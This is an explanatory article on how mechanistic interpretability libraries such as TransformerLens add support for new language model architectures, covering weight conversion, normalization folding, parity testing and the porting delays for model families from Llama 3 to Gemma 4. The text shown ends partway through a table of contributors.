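# Supporting new model architectures in interpretability tools: reimplementing, wrapping and bridging

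## Why does a new model family make work for interpretability tools?

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers examine the numbers a network computes between input and output, and many try to reverse-engineer the computation itself, which is called mechanistic interpretability. For language models, this requires software, such as TransformerLens or NNsight, that can intercept a calculation partway through, copy an intermediate result and optionally replace it. These packages work only if someone has identified where in a model's code each intermediate result appears, and the companies that release open models keep changing that code.

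### One token's path through the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, the last token is "is". The model looks this token up in an embedding table and gets a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of decoder blocks, often several dozen. Each block uses the vector to compute an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

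A typical block makes two additions, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron):

y = x + Attention(Norm(x))

z = y + MLP(Norm(y))

Here x is the residual stream entering the block and z is the stream leaving it. *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) reproduces the code that the Chinese model family GLM uses for each piece. The essay is by Hugging Face, the company that runs the main download site for open models.

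Norm controls the size of the vector. In GLM, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so Norm(x) = w · x / √(mean(x²) + ε). The constant ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero.

Attention lets "is" pick up information from "France". Three learned matrices turn the normalized vector into a query, a key and a value, and the code splits each into several heads. It then rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Within a head, the model takes the dot product of the query for "is" with the key of every token so far, divides by the square root of the head size, and converts the scores into attention probabilities, which sum to 1. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by these probabilities. A fourth matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the model adds the result to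 the residual stream.

The MLP treats each token separately. In GLM, one matrix produces a double-width vector, which the code splits into a "gate" half and an "up" half. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate, multiplies the two halves together and projects the product back to the width of the stream. After the last block, the model normalizes the vector once more, and the unembedding matrix turns it into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, with a high score for "Paris" if the model has learned the relevant geography.

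Every intermediate result on this path is an activation, and a named place where a tool can read or replace one is a hook point. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025), a paper about the interpretability library of the same name, describes three common uses. With the logit lens, a researcher reads the residual stream after, say, block 5 and applies the unembedding to it early to see which next word scores highest at that depth. With activation steering, the researcher edits the stream by adding a chosen vector at one layer, then lets the remaining blocks run. Patchscope moves an activation from one prompt into another.

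Some activations exist only under certain settings. Transformers, the library that most of these tools draw on, has an "eager" version of attention that produces the attention probabilities as a tensor (an array of numbers). Faster versions don't produce this tensor, so a researcher who wants the probabilities has to use the slower eager version.

### Weights need code

Most of the download for an open model consists of weights, which are large tensors with labels such as model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight. The labels and sizes hint at the model's structure but do not specify the order of the operations, the nonlinear function in the MLP or how the model encodes positions.

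Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the two other files that contain that information. A configuration file lists settings such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. A modeling file defines the layers and their mathematical operations. The software uses both files to build a model with random weights, then loads the published weights into it. If someone loads the same weights into code with the wrong nonlinear function, the model will usually still run, but its output will be wrong.

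For most open models, the modeling file comes from Transformers, a library maintained by Hugging Face. According to the front page of its documentation, *Transformers*, the library defines each model once, in PyTorch, and matches each new architecture to its original results. Training programs and inference engines then build on that definition instead of needing their own. If Transformers does not yet cover a model, the developer can publish a modeling file with the weights. Users load it by setting `trust_remote_code`, which runs the downloaded code on their own machine. Hugging Face advises them to pin a specific revision, because the developer may change the file later.

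Hugging Face wants Transformers to be the "source of truth" for model definitions, and interpretability researchers treat it that way in practice, but the library still has bugs. The notes for *Release v5.6.0*, from April 2026, include a fix that made the library's version of a DeepSeek-V3 component match the official one again. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed that republishes the library's announcements, reports a later case. CohereCompass, a base architecture for small specialized models, entered the library on 26 August 2026 with an error in its position encoding, which the release of 26 October corrected. Any copy of the position encoding code made before the fix would contain the same error.

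### The same part under different names

Hugging Face asks contributors to keep all of a model's logic in one file that a reader can follow from top to bottom. This policy leads to repeated code, and one short function for rotating vectors appears in more than 70 modeling files. The policy also allows different architectures to use different names for the same parts, as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Llama, Meta's open model family, do.

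| Part | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | transformer.wte | model.embed_tokens |
| Stack of blocks | transformer.h | model.layers |
| Attention, within a block | attn | self_attn |
| MLP, within a block | mlp | mlp |
| Final normalization | transformer.ln_f | model.norm |
| Unembedding | lm_head | lm_head |

A script that accesses transformer.h on a Llama model stops with an error, because Llama has no module at that path. Such errors are easy to spot and fix, but differences in what a module contains take more thought. Many Llama-style models compute the MLP's gate and up projections with separate matrices, gate_proj and up_proj, while GLM computes both with a single matrix called gate_up_proj. The arithmetic is equivalent, but a tool that reads the output of gate_proj will not find it in GLM, so the tool's author has to slice the gate half out of a larger tensor.

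The inconsistent names are hard to fix by renaming because Hugging Face has committed to not breaking public interfaces, and much outside code already uses the old names. Dumas blames the fragmentation on a design that puts flexibility ahead of consistency, whereas Hugging Face describes hundreds of architectures that share one structure. Both accounts are partly right. Contributors now build many new text models from Llama's parts and keep Llama's names, so the naming problem is worst for older and unusual models.

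### New checkpoint or new architecture?

People use the word "model" for both an architecture and a checkpoint. Hugging Face defines an architecture as the skeleton of a model and a checkpoint as a set of weights for that architecture. For example, BERT, an early language model from Google, is an architecture, and google-bert/bert-base-uncased is one of its checkpoints. A model family, such as Qwen3, is a group of checkpoints that one developer releases under one name, and it may use one or more architectures.

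Supporting a new checkpoint takes almost no work if the tool already supports its architecture. The researcher changes a name in one line of a script. At most, the tool's maintainers add the name to a list and confirm that the new configuration does not turn on an option that no earlier checkpoint used. A new architecture needs a port, which is the work of adding support for it to the tool.

A model's name doesn't reliably indicate whether its architecture has changed. In October 2026, Transformers added two models from the developer OpenBMB. MiniCPM-OCR, a document reader, has a new name but keeps the architecture of the earlier MiniCPM-V 4.6. MiniCPM-V 4.7 is named like a routine update, but it changes how the model numbers the positions of image tokens, so a tool that recomputed positions the old way would get them wrong.

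New architectures vary in how much they share with existing ones. GLM uses Llama's attention with one matrix redefined, and its MLP is taken unchanged from Microsoft's Phi-3. Contributors to Transformers can now write such a model as a short file of differences, which a script expands into full code. Hugging Face estimates that the model code its maintainers must look after by hand grew by about 362 lines a day before this system and about 25 a day after it. A tool that already supports the parent models should need little new code to support a model built this way. Other designs share much less. The original Mamba has no attention, and its descendants form a separate cluster in the library. Hy4-Preview, added in September 2026, replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones, so a researcher who asks for "the residual stream" must first decide which tensor that means.

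### How fast new architectures arrive

Hugging Face's Transformers library had 40 architectures when version 4 appeared in late 2020 and over 400 by December 2025, according to *Transformers v5* (2025). Compatible checkpoints rose from roughly 1,000 to more than 750,000 in that time, and the current figure in the project's README is over a million. The average therefore grew from about 25 checkpoints per architecture to nearly 1,900, so the great majority of new checkpoints need no port. But models that do need one still arrive steadily, and Hugging Face reports one to three new models every week for five years.

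New models arrive more unevenly than that average suggests. Version 4.57.0, in October 2025, added eleven, among them Qwen3-Next, OLMo 3 and LongCat-Flash. In January 2026 Hugging Face announced in the notes for version 5, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, that it would publish minor releases every week instead of every five weeks, to get new models to users sooner. The April release mentioned above added four models, none of them a general text generator. The release notes collected by Releasebot cover late summer and autumn 2026 in more detail.

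| Version | Date (2026) | Models presented as new | General-purpose language models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.16.0 and 5.16.1 | 26 August | 7 | 3 |
| 5.17.0 | 10 September | 7 | 2 |
| 5.18.0 | 30 September | 4 | 2 |
| 5.19.0 | 6 October | 1 | 0 |
| 5.20.0 and 5.20.1 | 15–16 October | 8 | 5 |
| 5.21.0 | 26 October | 6 | 1 |
| 5.22.0 | 29 October | 1 | 1 |

That makes 34 models in about nine weeks. The total is approximate because it includes MiniCPM-OCR, which has no new architecture, and omits Molmo2, which appears only among the smaller changes. Most of the 34 are speech, document, protein or embedding models that few interpretability researchers would ask for. The relevant demand on a tool such as TransformerLens comes from the other 14, which are general-purpose language models, several of which also accept images or sound. About three of these were added every two weeks.

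### Three responses and three costs

A tool's maintainers can support a new architecture in three ways. They can reimplement it, rewriting the computation in the tool's own code and loading the published weights, as TransformerLens originally did. They can wrap the original code, running it unchanged and attaching the tool from outside, as NNsight does. Or they can build a bridge, a wrapper that also gives every model the same hook-point names. An adapter file maps each architecture's modules to those names.

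Each approach takes three kinds of work. The most visible is the first port, the code someone must write before the new architecture runs under the tool. This may be a few lines of renaming or a full rewrite of an unfamiliar attention mechanism.

Developers then have to check the port, because it can load, run and produce fluent text even when some activation is slightly off or a hook point returns a different tensor from the one its name indicates. They usually test for the first fault with a parity test, which feeds the same input to the tool and the original code and confirms that the outputs agree within a stated numerical tolerance. Matching outputs do not rule out the second fault, so developers also have to check the hook points themselves.

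A port needs upkeep even after it works, because its upstream, the outside code that the tool wraps or copies, keeps changing. From version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple, a container with the tensor as its first item. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item of a layer's output had been getting the activations for the whole batch of prompts, but after the change it got only those for the first prompt. Version 5.6.0 broke any code that called a particular rotation function through the attention module. Versions 5.20.0 and 5.21.0, released eleven days apart, list nine breaking changes between them, although most of those concern tokenizers, caches and parallel computing and would not affect hook points.

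Maintainers can avoid such surprises by staying on an old version of Transformers, but then their tool usually can't support new models. A new architecture normally arrives only in a new version, which also includes everything else that has changed since the last one.

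## What does reimplementing a new architecture involve?

In versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, GPT-style language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, ran through a Python class called HookedTransformer. BERT and T5, two Google models with a different structure, had their own classes. HookedTransformer has its own code for embeddings, attention, MLPs and normalization, so it loads a model's weights from Hugging Face but doesn't use the modeling file. According to a comment at the top of the source, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), ordinary PyTorch implementations make it fairly easy to extract a model's weights but much harder to extract its activations. The developers wrote their own code so they could put a hook point on every activation they thought researchers would want.

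Version 3.0 deprecated HookedTransformer in favour of a bridge. The class still works throughout the 3.x releases and remains the best-documented example of reimplementation.

### One class with many settings

HookedTransformer is a single class that implements Llama, Qwen and other architectures. It reads a configuration object and builds an embedding, a stack of blocks, a final normalization and an unembedding. The settings select a variant of each part. For example, one sets the type of normalization, and another determines whether the model adds position vectors to the residual stream or rotates its queries and keys. A setting for GPT-J, an early open model, makes attention and the MLP read the same input instead of running one after the other.

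The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026) shows that by April 2026 the class had 64 settings of its own, plus some that it inherits. Some exist for a single model family. One divides the attention scores by the layer number, as a set of Stanford models does. Another reproduces a bug in models trained by Neel Nanda, the library's creator.

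A new architecture fits if some combination of these settings reproduces its computation. If none does, the contributor has to add a setting and the code that implements it to a class that many other models also use.

### Translating the configuration and the weights

Porting a model begins with translating its configuration. Hugging Face calls the width of the residual stream `hidden_size` and TransformerLens calls it `d_model`, and most other settings need a similar translation. The function that does this, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, takes a model's name and returns a HookedTransformer configuration. Some facts about an architecture, such as whether its MLP has a gate, may appear only in the modeling file, so the contributor has to read that code too.

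The contributor then writes a function that converts the weights. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/qwen2.py* (2025) shows the full function for Qwen2, Alibaba's 2024 model family. Most of its 41 statements rename or reshape a tensor.

| Qwen2 in Transformers | HookedTransformer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| embed_tokens | embed.W_E | none |
| input_layernorm | ln1.w | none |
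| self_attn.q_proj | attn.W_Q | split into heads |
| self_attn.o_proj | attn.W_O | split into heads |
| post_attention_layernorm | ln2.w | none |
| mlp.gate_proj | mlp.W_gate | transposed |
| mlp.up_proj | mlp.W_in | transposed |
| (no attention output bias) | attn.b_O | filled with zeros |

Splitting the weights into heads is the change that matters most to researchers. Suppose a small model has a residual stream of width 8 and two attention heads of size 3. Transformers stores the query weights for both heads in one 6 × 8 matrix, with head 0 in the first three rows and head 1 in the last three. The converter turns this into a 2 × 8 × 3 tensor, whose first index selects a head's 8 × 3 query matrix. If the contributor wrongly assumes that the rows alternate between heads, the result has the right shape and loads without an error, but each "head" contains weights from both.

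The zeros are there because the shared attention code always adds an output bias, and Qwen2 doesn't have one.

Two models can also use the same name for weights that do different things. In Qwen2, `post_attention_layernorm` normalizes the input to the MLP, so the converter puts it in the second normalization slot. In OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, the weight with that name normalizes the output of attention. Its converter, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026), puts it in the first slot. A contributor who copied the Qwen2 file and changed only the model's name would put the weight in the wrong slot.

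Google's Gemma models store each normalization scale minus one, so a reimplementation has to add the one back. Penzai, another library that runs models through its own code, does this when it loads the weights, according to its *gemma_from_pretrained_checkpoint*. Without the correction, a stored value of 0 would zero out an entry that the original model leaves unchanged.

### Gemma 2: old parts and new code

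Gemma 2 is an example of a model that the existing settings did not quite cover. Nanda added it to TransformerLens in pull request 650. It came out in version 2.2.0, according to *Transformer-lens*, the security company Safety's copy of the release notes. Much of the work was already done, because the library had supported the first Gemma models since version 1.15.0.

| Feature of Gemma 2 | What HookedTransformer needed |
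|---|---|
| RMS normalization, with one added to the scales | existing code |
| Rotary position encoding, base 10,000 | existing code |
| MLP with a gate | existing code |
| Several query heads sharing one key and value head | existing code |
| Attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens in every second layer | existing local-attention code |
| Normalization after attention and after the MLP | new setting and code |
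| Cap of 50 on attention scores | new setting and code |
| Cap of 30 on output scores | new setting and code |

NVIDIA's documentation describes the window and the caps, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the alternation between layers. Comments in the configuration source mark the last three features as used only in Gemma 2.

The extra normalization changes the structure of the block. Most recent models normalize what goes into attention and the MLP, whereas Gemma 2 also normalizes what comes out:

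y = x + Norm₂(Attention(Norm₁(x)))

z = y + Norm₄(MLP(Norm₃(y)))

The converter must therefore load two more sets of scales for each block. The contributor also has to decide where to put the hook point for the attention output, because that output passes through Norm₂ before it is added to the residual stream.

The caps are soft, so large values approach a limit gradually instead of being cut off at it. A score s with a cap c becomes c · tanh(s / c). With a cap of 50, an attention score of 5 becomes 4.98 and a score of 100 becomes 48.2. The cap on the output scores, or logits, keeps their order, so it never changes which next word ranks first. But it shrinks the gaps between large logits, so a researcher who measures how much one component raises the score for "Paris" has to decide whether to measure before or after the cap.

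It's hard to say whether such code is worth the effort. A setting added for Gemma 3 normalizes queries and keys, which Qwen3 and OLMo 3 also do. But in April 2026, nearly two years after Gemma 2 came out, the comments on the three settings added for it still listed no other model that used them.

### Registering the model and comparing logits

Before anyone can load the new model, the contributor adds its checkpoints to the library's list of accepted names. This may have been most of the work when TransformerLens 2.3.0 added Qwen2. The library had supported Qwen1.5, which has the same architecture, since 1.15.0, and the same converter handles both.

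Registration also involves the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. By default, HookedTransformer puts a beginning-of-sequence token before the prompt, even for models trained without one, because attention heads often attend to the first position when nothing else in the text is relevant to them. Some tokenizers already add this token and others don't have one, so the class lists five architectures, including Qwen3 and Phi, whose tokenizers need different treatment. A mistake here shifts every position by one, so a researcher who looks up the activation at "France" gets the activation at a neighbouring token instead.

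The contributor then runs a parity test, subtracting the Hugging Face model's logits from HookedTransformer's. Small differences are normal, because computers round after each operation and two mathematically equivalent programs may round in a different order. Large differences suggest a mistake. For Llama 2, the errors were around 1 until version 1.11.0 reduced them to about 0.0001, according to Safety. An error of 1 in the gap between two tokens' logits changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of 2.7, which is enough to spoil many experiments.

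### What the extra work buys

Reimplementation gives researchers one set of names and shapes for every model that HookedTransformer supports. `W_Q` is always indexed by head, then residual-stream width, then head size, whether the weights came from GPT-2 or Gemma 2. Code that loops over heads in one model will usually run on another with only the model name changed.

Writing their own code also lets the developers expose quantities that the original never computes separately. Hugging Face's attention code combines all the heads in a single matrix multiplication. HookedTransformer can instead calculate what each head adds to the residual stream, put a hook on each result and then sum them. It can also give each head a separate copy of the input, so that a researcher can change one head's input without affecting the others'. Both options use a lot of memory and are off by default.

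This uniformity has limits. In models where several query heads share a key and value head, the key tensors have fewer heads than the query tensors, and code written for GPT-2 may not handle that. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.6.0 added an option to give every query head its own copy of the shared key and value head. Version 2.11.0 made one of the separate-input options raise an error on such models.

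### Folding a normalization scale into the next layer

A uniform structure also makes it practical to rewrite the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse, which is called weight processing. The most common example is folding, which moves a normalization's learned scales into the next matrix.

Take the RMS normalization described earlier, and write r for the root mean square of the vector x and wᵢ for the learned scale on entry i. A linear layer with matrix W follows, with one row per input and one column per output. Ignoring the layer's bias, output j is

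outputⱼ = Σᵢ (wᵢ · xᵢ / r) · Wᵢⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ / r) · (wᵢ · Wᵢⱼ)

The second form lets the reimplementation multiply row i of W by wᵢ once, when the model loads, and leave the scale out of the normalization from then on.

If x = (1, 7), the mean of the squares is (1 + 49) / 2 = 25, so r = 5 (ignoring the tiny ε) and x / r = (0.2, 1.4). Let the scales be w = (2, 0.5) and W have rows (1, 3) and (4, −2).

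Without folding, the scaled vector is (0.4, 0.7) and the outputs are

0.4 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.2

0.4 × 3 + 0.7 × (−2) = −0.2

With folding, the rows of W become (2, 6) and (2, −1), and the vector that enters the matrix is (0.2, 1.4):

0.2 × 2 + 1.4 × 2 = 3.2

0.2 × 6 + 1.4 × (−1) = −0.2

The outputs match, but the folded matrix is easier to interpret. In the original matrix, the first output has weights of 1 and 4 on the two inputs, so it seems to depend four times as strongly on the second. The folded weights are both 2, so the inputs matter equally with the scales included. The only normalization left is the division by r, which is the same for every entry of the vector.

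Folding has to cover every matrix that multiplies the normalized vector. That means the query, key and value matrices for the normalization before attention, and the gate and up matrices for the one before a gated MLP. GPT-2's LayerNorm needs slightly more work, because it also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias. Multiplying that bias by W gives a constant vector, which the library can add to the next layer's own bias.

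Each new type of normalization can require changes elsewhere in the library. Version 1.14.0 added folding for RMS normalization, and version 2.3.0 extended a function that normalizes saved activations so that it also handled RMS normalization. Gemma 2's extra normalizations can't be folded this way because their output is added directly to the residual stream, which leaves no next matrix to absorb the scales. Moving the scales into the previous matrix doesn't work either, because that would change r.

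Folding also changes one activation. In the example, the vector entering the matrix is (0.2, 1.4) instead of (0.4, 0.7). A researcher who compares that vector with the original model's will see a mismatch even though the port is correct. Partly for this reason, the newer bridge makes processing optional.

### Corrections after first support

A working port still needs maintenance. Release 2.2.0 added Gemma 2, 2.3.0 added its 2B version, and 2.3.1 updated the family's attention scale, the divisor that is normally the square root of the head size.

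The release note gives no reason for the update, but the timing suggests that the mistake began upstream. In *9B*, Hugging Face user danielhanchen pointed out that the 9B model's configuration used 224 for this calculation, where Google's own code used 256. The 224 came from dividing the width of the residual stream by the number of heads, which gives the head size in many models but not in this one. Dividing by √224 instead of √256 makes every attention score about 7% too large before the cap. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a popular program that runs language models with its own C++ code, made the same correction in *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors*, while the NVIDIA documentation lists 224.

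A parity test could not have caught this mistake while both implementations used the wrong number. When Hugging Face corrected its configuration, anyone running the original code got the fix by downloading the new file. If a tool had copied the number, someone had to notice the correction and update the copy.

TransformerLens's first port of Llama 3.1 lacked an operation that the models need to encode positions correctly. Version 2.8.0 added configurations for the 8B and 70B models. Version 2.8.1 added the missing operation, called NTK-by-parts, and corrected the base of the models' rotary encoding.

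Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position increases. To make Llama 3.1 work on longer texts, Meta slowed down only the slower pairs. With the values in the TransformerLens configuration, a pair that makes a full turn in under 2,048 tokens keeps its speed, one that takes more than 8,192 tokens rotates at one eighth of its original speed, and the pairs in between get a blend of the two speeds. If a pair normally makes one turn every 16,384 tokens, the old method gives an angle of 90 degrees for two tokens 4,096 positions apart, and the new one gives about 11. Anyone who studied Llama 3.1 with version 2.8.0 would have to repeat the experiment to know whether the result holds, especially if it depended on long prompts.

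A reimplementation of Mistral AI's Mixtral can differ from the original model in ways that no correction to the code would fully remove. Each block contains eight MLPs, called experts, and a small gate picks two of them for each token. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one runs, and the error then grows. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test in half precision (16 bits per number), in which the absolute error in the logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002.

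That is small for most purposes, since a difference of 0.002 changes the ratio of two tokens' probabilities by about 0.2%. But a single figure for the spread may hide a few tokens that were routed to a different expert and had much larger errors. TransformerLens advises researchers to use higher precision or skip weight processing. Folding is mathematically exact, but it changes the numbers that the computer rounds.

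Some upkeep involves code that several models share. The release that introduced Gemma 2 also changed the shared MLP code and the GPT-2 implementation to match Hugging Face exactly, and the maintainers urged everyone in the release notes to upgrade for the better accuracy. One advantage of a single code path is that a fix to shared code can help many models at once, though a mistake can affect just as many.

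### Two obstacles for contributors

Volunteers did much of this work. A month after becoming the primary maintainer, Bryce Meyer wrote in the announcement *TransformerLens 2.0* that about 20 people had contributed to the roughly 30 pull requests merged in that time. From conversations with users, he identified two main problems with adding new models. Many people didn't know how to do it, and it was hard to make sure that the logits matched Hugging Face's.

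Meyer planned to write tutorials and to require a logit comparison with every new model. He recognized that this was a lot to ask of volunteers, so he also proposed a small tool that would calculate the logits and print a table for the pull request. The project could store the results and rerun the comparisons later to check that changes to the shared code had not altered older models. Version 2.8.1, which included the Llama 3.1 fix, also added a comparison tool.

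The project already tested the smallest model in each family, but the smallest Llama then had 7 billion parameters, too many for routine checks. Meyer suggested building a tiny version with random weights, which could be used to check whether the code loaded and ran consistently, but not whether the real model's outputs were accurate.

He also wrote that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and he expected the problem to grow quickly. He listed three possible solutions: plugins that people could publish themselves, configurations built from reusable pieces, and a general wrapper around Hugging Face models. Meyer doubted that any would fully solve the problem, but the bridge in version 3.0 is similar to the general wrapper.

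## How long did researchers wait for new models to be supported?

Porting lag is the time between a developer publishing a model's weights and a tool first supporting the model. TransformerLens supported some models within days but took more than a year to support Llama 4.

### Two ways to measure lag

The simplest measure is the number of days between a model's weights coming out and the first release that can load them. Gemma 2's weights came out on 27 June 2024, and TransformerLens 2.2.0 followed 11 days later, on 8 July. The release dates come from piwheels' *transformer-lens* (2025), a page on a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi.

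A stricter measure counts the days until the first release that fixes the port's known errors. Gemma 2's attention scale was wrong until version 2.3.1 came out on 13 August, a lag of 47 days. Researchers could start work at the earlier date given by the first measure, but their results became more trustworthy after the fix.

The stricter measure is hard to apply consistently. The release notes list general accuracy improvements in versions 2.2.0, 2.9.0 and 2.10.0. If each of these counted as a fix, almost every earlier port would count as unfinished until December 2024. The table below therefore counts only fixes that the notes link to a particular family. It also leaves out a repair to Llama's rotary encoding in version 2.15.1, because the notes don't list which Llama models it affected. If a family has no recorded fix, its port may have been right from the start, or it may have contained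 a mistake that nobody noticed.

The length of the wait for Qwen2 depends on what counts as a numerical error. TransformerLens added the family after 54 days, but by default it put a beginning-of-sequence token before every Qwen prompt until version 2.11.0, 207 days after the weights came out. A researcher who knew about the problem could have changed the setting in one line, so some people would not count this as a numerical error. The table includes it because anyone who used the default got different activations.

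### Lag for twelve model families

| Family | Weights published | Transformers support | TransformerLens support | Days to first support | Days to known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 18 Apr 2024 | existing code | 28 Apr 2024 | 10 | none listed |
| Qwen2 | 7 Jun 2024 | existing code | 31 Jul 2024 | 54 | 207 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 Jun 2024 | 27 Jun 2024 | 8 Jul 2024 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 Jul 2024 | 23 Jul 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | 91 | 95 |
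| Qwen2.5 | 19 Sep 2024 | existing code | 14 Dec 2024 | 86 | 103 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 Mar 2025 | 12 Mar 2025 | by Jun 2026 | at most 475 | unknown |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | 5 Apr 2025 | Jul–Aug 2026 | about 450–510 | unknown |
| Qwen3 | 29 Apr 2025 | 31 Mar 2025 | by Feb 2026 | at most 305 | unknown |
| gpt-oss | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2025 | unclear | unclear | unknown |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12 Feb 2026 | by Aug 2026 | Jul–Aug 2026 | about 140–200 | unknown |
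| Qwen3.5 (mixture-of-experts models) | 15 Feb 2026 | by Aug 2026 | Jul–Aug 2026 | about 135–200 | unknown |
| Gemma 4 | 2 Apr 2026 | by Jun 2026 | still waiting on 22 Jun 2026 | at least 81 | still waiting |

Most of the publication dates come from the developers' announcements. The dates for MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 come from *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), which compares ten new model designs. The date for Gemma 4 is the day Raschka added it to a longer comparison of architectures.

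The 2024 lags are accurate to within a day or so, but the later ones are less certain. A February 2026 documentation menu in TransformerLens' *Gallery* already lists a weight converter for Qwen3, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3 module*, which was online by June 2026, describes an adapter for Gemma 3. Both models could have gained support much earlier, so their figures are upper limits. Support for OpenAI's gpt-oss is even harder to date, because the current maintainer, Jonah Larson, doesn't name it among his examples of supported families in the announcement of version 3.0 but ends the list with "many more".

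The dates for Llama 4, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5 are approximate for a different reason. Their adapters entered the TransformerLens repository in a single large batch, which coding agents helped to write. Judging by the neighbouring changes in *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a copy of the repository from early September 2026, the batch was added in about July or August. Anyone who installed the library in the usual way also had to wait for the next release. Some of the smaller Qwen3.5 models may have worked sooner, though, because their adapters reused components that the library already had for that family.

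Hardly any of the delay came from Transformers. Hugging Face's *Gemma 3* dates the library's code for that model to 12 March, the day Google announced it and released the weights, although the page lists the release date as 25 March. Hugging Face's *Qwen3* dates that family's code to 31 March 2025, about four weeks before the weights came out. Transformers added support for Llama 4 and gpt-oss in new versions on the models' release days (*New Model Additions*; *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*). In most cases, researchers could therefore run the original model immediately and had to wait only for TransformerLens.

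The amount of new code doesn't explain the delays well either. Gemma 2 needed three new features and took 11 days, whereas Qwen2.5 took 86 days even though TransformerLens already supported Qwen2, which has the same architecture. TransformerLens also added Llama 3.2 before the older Llama 3.1. Version 2.7.0 added Llama 3.2 on 27 September 2024, two days after Meta published the model, and Llama 3.1 followed on 22 October.

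The quick port of Llama 3.2 must have been wrong for 29 days. Llama 3.2 uses the same adjusted rotary encoding as Llama 3.1, and TransformerLens had no code for that adjustment until version 2.8.1, on 26 October.

### Why models that are still waiting matter

The mean wait across supported models underestimates the average lag, because it leaves out the models with the longest waits, which nobody has ported yet.

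Suppose the sample is Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 4, and the date is 1 January 2026. Researchers had waited 10, 11 and 54 days for adapters for the first three, an average of 25. Llama 4 still had no adapter after 271 days, so that average would leave it out. Counting it at 271 raises the average to about 87 days, which is still too low because the wait was not over. The Llama 4 adapter arrived at least 450 days after the weights were released, bringing the average for the four to over 130.

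Statisticians call an unfinished wait like this one right-censored, meaning the true wait is at least as long as the one observed. Censoring affects the median less than the mean. The median for those four models is 32.5 days, halfway between 11 and 54, no matter how long Llama 4 takes. The median can be calculated this way as long as fewer than half the models are still unsupported.

A sample taken soon after a group of models comes out can also mislead, because an average of finished waits includes only the models that were supported quickly. For example, Releasebot reports that Transformers added Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. An average calculated the next day would include that model only if TransformerLens already supported it, with a lag of at most one day.

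Counting only models that somebody requested would also change the result. A delay in supporting a model affects nobody if nobody wants to use it. Ideally, each wait would be counted from the first request, but requests are scattered across issues, Slack messages and private conversations.

### Did lag fall after version 3.0?

*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of versions 1 and 2. Larson writes that support fell behind the field and open issues requesting particular models kept accumulating. The bridge, released with version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, was meant to fix this.

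The number of supported models rose sharply. By Larson's count, version 2.0 covered about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The totals are not fully comparable because families and architectures are different units. The number of models grew partly because a bridge can load any checkpoint whose architecture has an adapter, while HookedTransformer accepted only names on a list. This change should nearly eliminate delays like the one for Qwen2.5.

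The lag for new architectures shows no such improvement. Ten well-known models from 2023 and 2024, listed in the next part, had a median lag of 45 days. Gemma 4 had already gone 81 days without support when Larson reviewed its adapter on 22 June 2026, and 66 of those days came after the release of version 3.0. Support for MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.5's mixture-of-experts models took between four and a half and six and a half months.

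These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the bridge. Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 came out about two months before version 3.0, while Larson was finishing it, and after its release there was then a backlog to clear. All three models also have unusual features, so they might have taken even longer under the old system. A fair test would use architectures published after April 2026, such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Tencent's Hy4-preview, both of which *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records on 29 August. It would compare their waits with those of equally unusual models from 2024, but there are too few dated cases to do that yet.

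Transformers had Llama 4's code from the day the model was released, and TransformerLens had a beta version of the bridge before the end of 2025. In principle, an adapter could have followed soon afterwards, but Llama 4 didn't get one until at least ten weeks after the final release of TransformerLens 3.0. The bridge reduces the work of porting a model, but someone still has to choose the model, write the adapter and get it reviewed.

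Researchers who wanted to study Scout or Maverick, the two Llama 4 models Meta released, may have had to wait even longer than the mid-2026 date in the table suggests. The new adapter handles Llama 4's text-only class, but Meta published the full-size models in a multimodal class that also takes images. The contributors noted that no full-size, text-only checkpoint was publicly available, so they tested the adapter on a tiny model with random weights. It is unclear whether the adapter could load Scout or Maverick in their published form.

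### Maintainers, volunteers and money

Volunteers contributed most of the ports. The release notes name each port's contributor, so readers can compare ports by people who ran the project with ports by everyone else.

| Model | Weights published | Added by | Days to first support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 25 Sep 2024 | Meyer, then maintainer | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 18 Apr 2024 | outside contributor | 10 |
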